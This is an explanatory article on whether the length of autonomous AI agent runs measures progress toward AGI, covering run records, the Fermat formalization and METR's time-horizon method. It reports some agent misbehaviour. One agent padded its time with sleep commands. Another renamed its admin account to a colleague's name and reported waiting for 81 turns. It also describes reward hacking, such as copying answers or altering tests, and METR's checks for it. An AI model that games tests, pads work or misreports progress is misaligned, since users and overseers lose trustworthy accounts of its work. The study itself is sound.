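# Is the length of time an AI system can work unsupervised a measure of progress toward artificial general intelligence?

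## What an unsupervised run is and how its length is counted

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer. It runs commands, reads the results and continues until it finishes a task or gives up. Companies that build agents often report how long one has worked without human help, and reported figures include seven hours, thirty hours and eleven days. Many readers take these figures as signs of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI).

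AGI, in the plainest sense, is a system that matches skilled people across most cognitive work, so one that wrote excellent software but failed at everything else would not qualify. Some people instead set the bar at an ordinary worker, and others at the best experts. Some count only paid work, and some also require that the system learn an unfamiliar job roughly as a new employee would.

People also disagree about what the long runs show. Some see the runs themselves as a sign of progress, since an agent that loses its way cannot sustain one. Others prefer to count the time a skilled person would need for the same task. Sceptics reply that no measure of length captures breadth of ability, and many engineers care less about duration than about how an agent saves its work and recovers from errors. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "length" for at least six different quantities.

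### The agent loop

A language model by itself produces text and stops. To make an agent, a developer puts the model in a loop. The model receives a task and chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test. A program carries out the action and returns the result, the model reads it and chooses the next action, and so on until the model gives a final answer. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reduces the definition to "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. (Anthropic makes the Claude models.)

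Most trips through this loop are short. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, in their daily work. The median request took 38 seconds. The average request took about nine model calls, eleven tool calls and 4.3 minutes.

The software around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. It calls the model, passes its commands to the tools, retries after failures and selects what the model sees next. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, so a record run depends on both. For example, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design in which a log of every event sits outside the program that runs the loop. If that program crashes, a fresh copy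 reads the log and resumes from the last event. Without the log, the same model's run would have ended at the crash.

The context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, also makes long work difficult. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Every command and result takes up space in the window, and Anthropic reports that models recall its contents less accurately as it fills. A new window starts empty. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by VentureBeat, write that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

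Scaffolds deal with this in several ways. Under compaction, the model summarises the history and continues from the summary. The agent can also write notes to files and read them back, or hand parts of the job to sub-agents, which work in their own windows and return a page or two of findings. Each method loses some information, and nobody knows in advance which details a later step will need. An agent that works for days therefore restarts many times from its own records. A large context window does not by itself make an agent good at long tasks. Chen and colleagues point out that a scaffold can also carry out a task of many steps with a small window by summarising heavily.

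### What "unsupervised" can mean

A run may count as unsupervised because no person is present, because the agent needs no approval for its actions, or because nobody corrects it. Runs often meet some of these conditions but not others. By default, Claude Code requires its user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users switch to fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users more often watch the agent work instead of approving each action, and they interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. The agent also pauses to ask the user questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than users interrupt it.

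The length of an unsupervised run depends on how the term is defined, as a ten-day project at the software company Salesforce shows. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) had an agent reproduce a published result in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by reward. The agent went through 47 context resets. A person checked in once a day, and the agent referred 25 matters to that person, including nine decisions it had no authority to make. Nobody was present for most of the ten days, so the project could be counted as one long unsupervised run. Strictly, though, an unsupervised run is a stretch of work in which no person corrects, redirects or approves anything. By that definition the project was a series of runs, few of which can have lasted much more than a day. Nijkamp and colleagues define autonomy without reference to time, as the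 share of decisions an agent makes without a person.

### Six quantities that go by the name of length

| Quantity | What it counts | What can raise it while the others barely move |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Clock time from the start of the run to its end | The agent sits idle, waiting for a reply or a timer |
| Active working time | Time in which the model produces text or a tool runs | A slow test fills minutes that would otherwise have been idle |
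| Steps or tool calls | Rounds of the loop, or single actions | The agent issues ten small commands one by one instead of together |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | The model re-reads a longer history at every step |
| Human time | How long a skilled person takes to do the task | The agent gets a harder task and finishes it just as fast |
| Time between interventions | The stretch from one human correction, instruction or approval to the next | The user turns on automatic approval |

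Runtime and active working time can differ enormously. The average session in the data of Zhu and colleagues lasted 8.2 hours from beginning to end. The model was producing text for about 16 minutes of that and tools were running for about 24. For nearly all the rest, the agent was waiting for the developer to come back. (The median session lasted five minutes; a small number of sessions that people left open for days pull the average up.)

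Even active time is a poor measure of the model, because tools take up so much of it. In the tests reported in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), tool execution accounted for 54 to 73% of clock time, depending on the model. Faster machines for running code would have shortened those runs without changing the models. A customer can also pay for the option described on Anthropic's *Fast mode* page, which makes the same model's output up to 2.5 times faster without changing its capabilities.

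A user can lengthen a run just by asking the agent to work longer. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents 222 tasks, each with an added instruction saying how long to work. They ran every task at three requested durations, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran about 12 times longer on the longest request than on the shortest, but its score rose on only 23% of tasks and stayed the same on 64%. The researchers then read the records of 49 Astra runs that had ended on time on multi-step tasks. In 11, the agent was still changing its result near the end or waiting for a job it needed. In 24, it was re-checking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a sleep command until the time was up. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever duration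 was requested. Ranking the two by runtime on the longest requests would therefore mainly measure how closely they follow an instruction about time.

Some researchers count tokens instead of time. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stateless Language Agents* that clock time depends on the speed of the model, the speed of the tests, the system's overhead and the number of agents working in parallel. In their system, going from one worker to fifteen cut the elapsed time about sevenfold. Counting tokens avoids these problems, but a run can also use many tokens without making progress. In one run of an earlier research system, which was trying to speed up code for graphics chips, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. Its agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions contained no tool calls.

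Human time is a property of the task, so it does not depend on how any agent performs. The evaluation organisation METR uses it to compute a system's time horizon, which is the human time of tasks that the system completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon does not measure how long an agent can act alone, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts work as one long task only if its parts are connected. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, although an agent that took them in order could run for weeks.

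The remaining measure is the time between interventions, which comes closest to what the announcements seem to promise. Anthropic uses a similar measure in Claude Code, the time from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. It calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because a more capable model may finish the same work sooner, so progress could shorten the measured time.

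### The length a task requires and the length a run takes

Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions needed to get from the starting point to completion. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call this the required horizon, and call the number a run actually takes the realized horizon. They note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Someone who sees only the eighty operations might mistake a small task done badly for a large one.

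Their example comes from a simulated software company. The agent's task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions, with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Only two of the 98 actions, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes.

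An agent may also run longer because it works more carefully. Suppose a firm asks two agents to move its billing records to a new database, a job that would take a skilled engineer two working days. Agent A finishes in 40 minutes and agent B in 9 hours, both without intervention, and both results pass the same tests. The run times alone don't show which agent is more capable.

By runtime B is far ahead, and a press release could credit it with nine hours of autonomous work. By human time they are level at sixteen hours, since the task was the same. Comparing the agents requires knowing how B spent its extra eight hours and twenty minutes. B may have run on slower servers, in which case the gap has nothing to do with ability. It may have damaged a table early on and spent most of the day repairing it, which would make A the better agent, though B deserves some credit for the repair. Or B may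 have gone through old invoices that the tests don't cover and found duplicates that A copied across without noticing. In that case B did the better job, but neither its runtime nor its test results would show it.

Real comparisons have the same ambiguity. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had agents rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 worked nearly five times as long as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (85 minutes on average, against 17.5) and passed 65.1% of the tests, against 60.5%. The gap in scores was wider with a later pair of models. Opus 5 took a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%, while GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop after about half an hour and scored 82.0%. The agents also differed in model, scaffold and serving speed, so neither result isolates the effect of working longer.

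Agent B has at least shown that it can keep a single job on track for nine hours, probably across several context resets, and reach a correct result. A may be able to do that too, but a job it can finish in 40 minutes doesn't test this. To find out, the firm would have to give both agents a job so large that even A needs all day.

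## The case that long uninterrupted runs show progress

People who see long runs as progress start from how much longer AI systems can now stay on task. According to Fortune (2026), models could do so for a few seconds in the early days of ChatGPT, then for minutes, and later for hours. Few agents before 2025 could have attempted a long unsupervised job. Agents built on the early models lost track of the goal, repeated commands that had just failed, or gave up. Ars Technica, in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*, attributed these failures to accumulating errors and full context windows.

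### Endurance as a necessary condition

A long run requires several abilities at once. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* described Claude Opus 4 as able to sustain work on tasks of thousands of steps. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step and never notices its mistakes. Its chance of getting through 3,000 steps without one is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. An agent that regularly finishes such tasks must make far fewer mistakes or repair most of them. It also needs a plan, since the last result alone rarely shows what to do next, and good notes, since its context window fills many times.

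Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave an example of planning over a long job in an interview for Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* series. He said earlier models had struggled with a particular software migration, but Claude Fable 5 began by writing down the conditions that the migration must not break, and then worked within them. Anthropic published the interview to promote the model, so it can't show how often Fable 5 does this.

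AGI would have to do some jobs that take people weeks. An engineer may need a week to replace a payment system, and a lawyer may need a month to prepare a case. An agent that loses track of its task every ten minutes can help with such jobs but can't take them over. Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025) says that agents must keep working on a single task for hours, which many earlier models could not do. Any system that matches skilled people across most cognitive work must be able to do the same. Endurance is therefore necessary for AGI, though a system can have it and still fall far short of AGI.

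### From seven hours to several weeks

The seven-hour figure comes from Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that tested Opus 4 before its release. VentureBeat called the run a quantum leap and wrote that AI could now stay focused for an entire workday. Dianne Penn, of Anthropic's technical staff, told Fortune (2025) that the new models were "a very large change and leap" in what such systems could do.

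Anthropic's *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code* describes how the engineer Kenta Naruse asked the agent to add a feature to vLLM, a large open-source library for running language models. The feature extracts activation vectors, which are lists of numbers from inside a model as it works. The agent finished in a single run, and its results matched those of a reference method to 99.9%, a clear standard of success that a person could check. But Naruse said, "I just provided occasional guidance," so under the strict definition the seven hours were several shorter unsupervised runs. Anthropic also did not say how many jobs Rakuten had tried the model on.

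Four months later the figure was thirty hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* has one sentence on it, which describes the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". The announcement names no task, test of success or number of attempts. The best-known details come from Field (2025), *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents*, which reported that the model had built a chat application like Slack, about 11,000 lines long, and stopped only when it had finished. Fortune (2025) added that it had worked "with minimal oversight", which is a weaker claim than no oversight. That rate is about six lines a minute, much slower than a model can write. Most of the time must have gone on something else, and it matters a good deal whether that was, for example, testing, rewriting or waiting.

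In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported runs of about a week or longer. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working on one project at once. In their best-known task, the agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Fortune reported that the browser "kind of works". Another run, which moved Cursor's own code from one web framework to another, lasted over three weeks. Willison (2026), a developer outside Cursor, explains that planning agents created the tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent in the same system decided after each cycle whether the project was complete.

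Cursor's comparison of models is better evidence that long runs show progress than its browser is. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models were much better at following instructions, keeping focus and avoiding drift on very long runs. Changing the model would have made no difference if endurance came entirely from the scaffold.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had worked for 88 hours and solved the Navier-Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations that describe fluid flow. According to Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026), OpenAI reported another 17 hours of formal verification. Mathematicians outside the company had not yet reviewed the company's paper, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

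### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic has documented one long run in much more detail than the rest. In September 2026 it published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude had written in eleven days. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages that rely on a great deal of earlier mathematics. Formalizing such a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community project to do this in 2024, with funding until 2029.

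The agents that produced the Fermat proof worked in parallel under one researcher, Tianyi Peng. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* mentions dozens of them, although headlines like this one made it easy to picture one model working alone. The agents' early attempts failed. They made some progress, then lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. Columbia DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from these failed attempts.

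The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had built. It keeps a graph of theorem statements, in which each statement points to the smaller ones that its proof depends on. An agent can split a hard statement into pieces, and other agents can use the graph to find which pieces are ready to prove. Each piece has its own files, so many agents can work without interfering with one another. The graph also served as the project's memory, so an agent whose context window had filled could look up what remained to be done.

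Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its agents started in the early hours of August 7, 2026, and had proved more than 10,000 theorems by the sixth day. They underestimated their own speed. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks to finish Mazur's theorem, a result about elliptic curves that the proof needs, but they finished it that evening.

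The agents also made mistakes and caught many of them. Before working on a statement, they usually checked that it was true as written. On the ninth day they found one that was false, corrected it, and completed the whole branch of the proof less than three hours later. On the last morning one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case for which the first had only given an argument. That evening an agent reconsidered its approval of a different lemma after another agent objected, and found that the approval had been wrong. These recorded corrections are examples of the self-correction that the necessary-condition argument predicts.

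The agents proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on August 17. Prove2Me had checked each proof only against the statements directly beneath it, so the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built them as a single project the day after. Two outside programs then checked the result. One confirmed that the agents had proved the right theorem, and the other, an independent version of Lean's core, accepted every step. Buzzard compiled and checked the proof himself, according to The Next Web. He told Anthropic that it rests on "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

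People wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal, but they did set priorities. In one of two messages Anthropic quotes, Peng wrote "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents also followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. The project lasted eleven days, but that is weak evidence of how long any one agent kept track of what it was doing, because the graph divided the work into tens of thousands of pieces.

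The proof is correct but awkward to use. It runs to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof. Claude reported that about two in five of the theorem statements repeat a statement in another file word for word, and that 5,672 files needed individual repair after an update to Lean and Mathlib.

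A second Anthropic run, in November, proved the theorem much faster. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers that finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the first run, and its proof was a seventh as long. No researcher steered the agents this time, and they shared their work through an ordinary database instead of Prove2Me. The only prompts during the run were 19 automatic messages that told the lead how much time remained and encouraged it to continue. The team did have a head start, because it was given a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

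Claude's November run was much shorter than its August run, but it had less supervision, used fewer tokens and produced a tidier result. If runtime were the measure, Claude would appear to have become nine times worse between the two, although the runs differ in too many ways for a clean comparison of models.

### What a record run leaves out

A record run is the best of some number of attempts, and companies seldom publish how many they made. Suppose an agent completes a thirty-hour job 5% of the time. A company that tries the job fifty times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), which it can truthfully announce. If a customer tries the job once, the agent will probably fail. Readers of the announcement can't tell this agent from one that succeeds 90% of the time.

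The missing number matters less for the Fermat proof, because a theorem needs proving only once and failed attempts don't make the proof less correct. Those attempts do matter for predicting how the next project will go. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting that several attempts failed before the eleven-day run. It also disclosed that more than half of its 100-agent runs, on a single shared machine, had to stop or restart because memory, disk or processing power ran out. Those failures had nothing to do with the agents' ability to stay on task, which is another reason not to treat run length as a property of the model.

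How long a run lasts depends on how a programmer sets it up, as well as on serving speed and idle time. An engineer at Anthropic put a team of agents into a loop to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and told them to continue until it was perfect. The engineer remarks that they had no choice, because "The loop runs forever". However, one agent ended its own run when it accidentally killed the program that kept it going.

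A weaker model sometimes runs longer than a stronger one, because the planning that is supposed to make long runs possible can also make them unnecessary. A tester at Cursor, interviewed in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, asked two models to land a simulated spacecraft on the moon. An earlier Claude Opus model worked for more than twelve hours without landing it. Claude Fable 5 first flew a trial mission into orbit to collect data, used the data to plan the next attempt, and landed within a couple of hours.

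Run length also doesn't account for the number of agents, so an hour-long run with a thousand agents counts as one hour. Multiplying the number of agents by the hours gives a rough upper limit on the work done, since some agents will have waited for others.

| Run | Clock time | Agents | Agent-hours, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten's vLLM feature | 7 hours | One | 7 |
| Fermat, November 2026 | 28.7 hours | 1,000 | 28,700 |
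| Navier-Stokes | 88 hours, before verification | 10,000 | 880,000 |
| Cursor's browser | Close to a week | Hundreds | Tens of thousands or more |
| Fermat, August 2026 | 11 days | Dozens | Around 10,000 |

The August proof took the most clock time of the five but fewer agent-hours than any other team run. The Navier-Stokes agents did up to a century of work in under four days.

The August run produced about six billion output tokens. At the price of $40 per million listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), those tokens would cost about $240,000, and the November run's would cost about $80,000. Neither sum includes the text that the agents read, and the first run used an internal model with no public price. Either sum is probably less than the cost of years of work by mathematicians. But a company can pay to run the same model for longer or with more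 agents, so a new record may reflect a larger budget.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that rising spending may lie behind the growth in the size of tasks that agents can complete. Over seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and came to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Greater efficiency offset part of this, but Ord finds it plausible that the cost of the best performance has also grown exponentially. If tasks become three times longer each year and the cost also triples, having an AI do an hour's worth of human work costs the same as before. If the cost grows faster than that, the record runs are possible only at a price few would pay. Critics reply that successive frontier models have not become more expensive relative to paying people for the same work, and that a tight cap on spending barely slows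 the trend. If they are right, Ord's worry applies more to particular record runs than to the field as a whole.

A long, well-funded run can still fail to produce a result. In November 2026 a company called Brilliant set a fleet of agents to work in public on P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reports that after about twenty hours the fleet had run 5,369 sessions and proved 457 lemmas that passed checking in Lean. Maier saw no sign that this work had brought the problem closer to an answer.

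### When endurance stops being the bottleneck

If every AGI would pass a certain endurance test, passing it is stronger evidence that a system is an AGI when fewer non-AGI systems can pass. By Bayes' rule, if a share q of non-AGI systems would pass, a pass multiplies the odds that the system is an AGI by 1/q. If only one non-AGI system in twenty can pass, the odds rise twentyfold, though they remain low if they started very low. Once nine in ten can pass, the odds rise by only about a tenth. Failing the test rules a system out in either case.

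When agents lost track of a task after ten minutes, that weakness limited almost everything else they could do, and each extra hour made new kinds of work possible. The step from minutes to hours in 2025 was therefore important, even if the seven-hour figure rests on one customer's account of one task. Going from three days to six adds much less if agents now fail mainly for other reasons, such as misjudging what the user wanted.

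Endurance is at least partly no longer the bottleneck. At Rakuten, where the first record was set, agents now work unattended for hours. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Yusuke Kaji, who runs AI for the business, describes human judgment as the new limit. But endurance isn't a solved problem, and Anthropic's user guide for its November 2026 model, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, still has a section on what to do when an agent stops before the work is done.

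Defenders of long runs can accept nearly all of this and still point to the results. Rakuten has a feature that gives the right numbers, and Anthropic has a proof that Lean accepts. Defenders can argue that a system able to produce such things can do more than the systems of 2023, regardless of how long the agents idled or how many attempts failed. This argument seems right for the Fermat proof, partly because a computer could check every line. It works less well for the browser, and hardly at all for the thirty-hour chat application, since Anthropic released no test of the application with the announcement.

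If the evidence of progress is the finished product rather than the length of the run, as the reply implies, then the November proof is at least as strong evidence as the August one, although it took a ninth of the time. A thirty-hour run that produces something nobody has tested is very little evidence. The relevant measure is then the size and difficulty of the finished job, which people usually express as the time a skilled person would need to do it.

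## The case for counting the human time a task takes

Claude's second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about a ninth as long as its first, although the theorem had not become any easier for people to formalize. METR therefore measures the size of a task by how long it takes people, and compares AI systems by the size of the tasks they can complete.

Kwa, West and colleagues set out METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They argued that ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, are poor measures of progress over many years. Models soon score close to 100% on a benchmark, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable with the old one's. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts weak and strong models on a single scale. On that scale, GPT-2 (2019) scores two seconds and OpenAI's o3 (2025) scores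 about 110 minutes.

Human time is also a meaningful unit outside a laboratory. Knowing that an agent completes about half of the programming jobs that take a person two hours is more useful to a manager than knowing that it scored 71% on a benchmark.

### A time horizon is not a runtime

METR says on its results page that "time horizon" does not mean a limit on how long an agent can keep going, though the phrase sounds like that and many people have read it that way. Thomas Kwa responds to misinterpretations of the measure in a January 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*.

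Agents work faster than people mainly because they take fewer actions. An agent can often write a program in one attempt where a person would try several versions, and it needs to look up less. Many agents also write code faster than any engineer can type. METR does not publish the agents' times because they vary so much depending on the setup and which company serves the model.

A model's runtime can therefore differ greatly from its time horizon. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in Anthropic's thirty-hour announcement, at 122 minutes. It estimated 86 minutes for Claude Opus 4, the model in Rakuten's seven-hour run, and later revised that to 101.

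### Choosing tasks that hang together

METR wants tasks that a person or an agent can start from written instructions, without knowing a project's history, and that have a clear standard of success a program can check. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and thirty hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research problems in machine learning.

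One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four files, takes about three seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster by moving its calculations to a graphics chip.

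A large amount of work makes a long task only if its parts depend on one another. In METR's example, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because each can be solved separately. A thousand people, or a thousand copies of an agent, could finish them in an hour, and getting one wrong would not make the next any harder. METR treats searching ten million words of text for a few facts the same way. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried, so adding people does little to shorten the work.

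Large projects often mix the two kinds of work. In the August Fermat run, agents proved thousands of small statements in parallel, but they also had to work out which statements would together prove the theorem. It isn't obvious how many hours such a project should count for, and its human time would be a guess in any case, because nobody has timed a person doing all of it.

### Timing people

METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

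The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For two attempts, this means multiplying the times and taking the square root. If one engineer takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, whereas the ordinary average is five. The geometric mean suits a method that counts in doublings because it treats double the typical time and half the typical time as equally far from the middle. It also gives less weight to one very slow contractor than the ordinary average does.

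In the two collections that contain the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. The researchers had no human timings to use for 21 tasks, so they relied on their own estimates.

The contractors are also new to each task. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. If the same ratio held everywhere, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would have an even chance of completing a job that takes an insider about half an hour to an hour and a half.

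### Running the agents and looking for cheating

METR chooses a scaffold for each model by testing it on a small separate set of tasks, to avoid tuning the agent to the main suite. The agent then attempts every task in the main suite six times, starting afresh each time, within a limit on tokens and time. Kwa and colleagues used eight attempts. For tasks that produce a graded score, METR sets a pass mark from human results. To pass a RE-Bench task, for example, an agent must match the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

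An agent can also pass a test without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. It might copy the expected answers from a file, or change the test so that anything passes. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles their scores. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens to finish. The roughly one thousand runs should take about a day, but the testing software breaks, some tasks need repair, and the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

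### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of how often the agent succeeded at it. It fits a curve to these results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer:

logit(p) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%.

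Suppose an agent has a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.6, a value invented for this example. A one-hour task is three halvings below the horizon, so the logit is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the success rate is about 86%. A 32-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the logit is −1.2 and the success rate is about 23%. The same relationship gives the 80% horizon. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, whose natural logarithm is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 2.3 halvings below 8 hours, or about 1.6 hours.

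The invented β is close to the one given by METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform* as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Putting both into the formula gives a β of about 0.56.

Two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability. If β were 1 instead of 0.6, the agent with the 8-hour horizon would succeed at 95% of one-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about three hours. But it would do worse on very long tasks, succeeding at only 12% of those that take 32 hours. A company that wants an agent for routine one-hour jobs should therefore prefer the steeper curve (β = 1), while a mathematician who needs one success on a huge problem should prefer the shallower one.

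Many users would want a success rate much higher than 80%. In the worked example, the 99% horizon is less than two and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate.

The formula also gives a rough way to interpret a record run. With a horizon of 122 minutes and a β of 0.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have about a 9% chance of completing a task that takes a person thirty hours. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the tasks on which METR can measure the model reliably. If it is roughly right, a company that tried the model on ten such tasks could expect about one success, which it could then announce.

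### What "50%" hides

A 50% horizon of two hours might mean that the agent has an even chance at each two-hour task, or that it can do half of them and not the rest. METR says the truth is somewhere in between. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An agent with an even chance of success at every task would fail all six attempts on only one task in 64. GPT-5's failures were instead concentrated in particular tasks, so something that human time doesn't measure made those tasks hard for it. A second attempt is therefore worth making on some tasks and a waste of money on others. An agent can also be dependable at a job well beyond its 80% horizon if it always gets that kind of job right.

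Human time predicts difficulty quite well across the whole suite. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. But the relationship may be weaker at some task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems.

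### From two seconds to 27 hours

Using the original suite, Kwa and colleagues found that the longest 50% horizon among AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

They attribute the growth mainly to greater reliability, better reasoning, better tool use and a greater ability to adapt to mistakes. To see how failures had changed, they read the records of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, compared with two for o1. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4, although the tasks it failed were harder. Defenders of long runs also value the ability to recover from mistakes. A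 time horizon reflects that ability when it leads to a finished task, but does not count the hours the system takes.

METR's tasks soon became too easy for the best models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the original tasks had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR released a second version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed timed attempts at only five of those 31, and METR used estimates for the rest. The measurements at the top of the scale, which attract the most attention, were therefore the least based on timed human work.

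To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. It was running short of them in February, when it measured Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon measured by the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March that forecast seemed much too conservative, though Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally. In May METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite.

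Adding longer tasks to the test suite is expensive because people have to do them to establish how long they take. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That is more human work than Kwa and colleagues used for the whole original suite. The cost roughly doubles each time the tasks double in length, so if horizons keep growing exponentially, the cost of measuring them this way will too.

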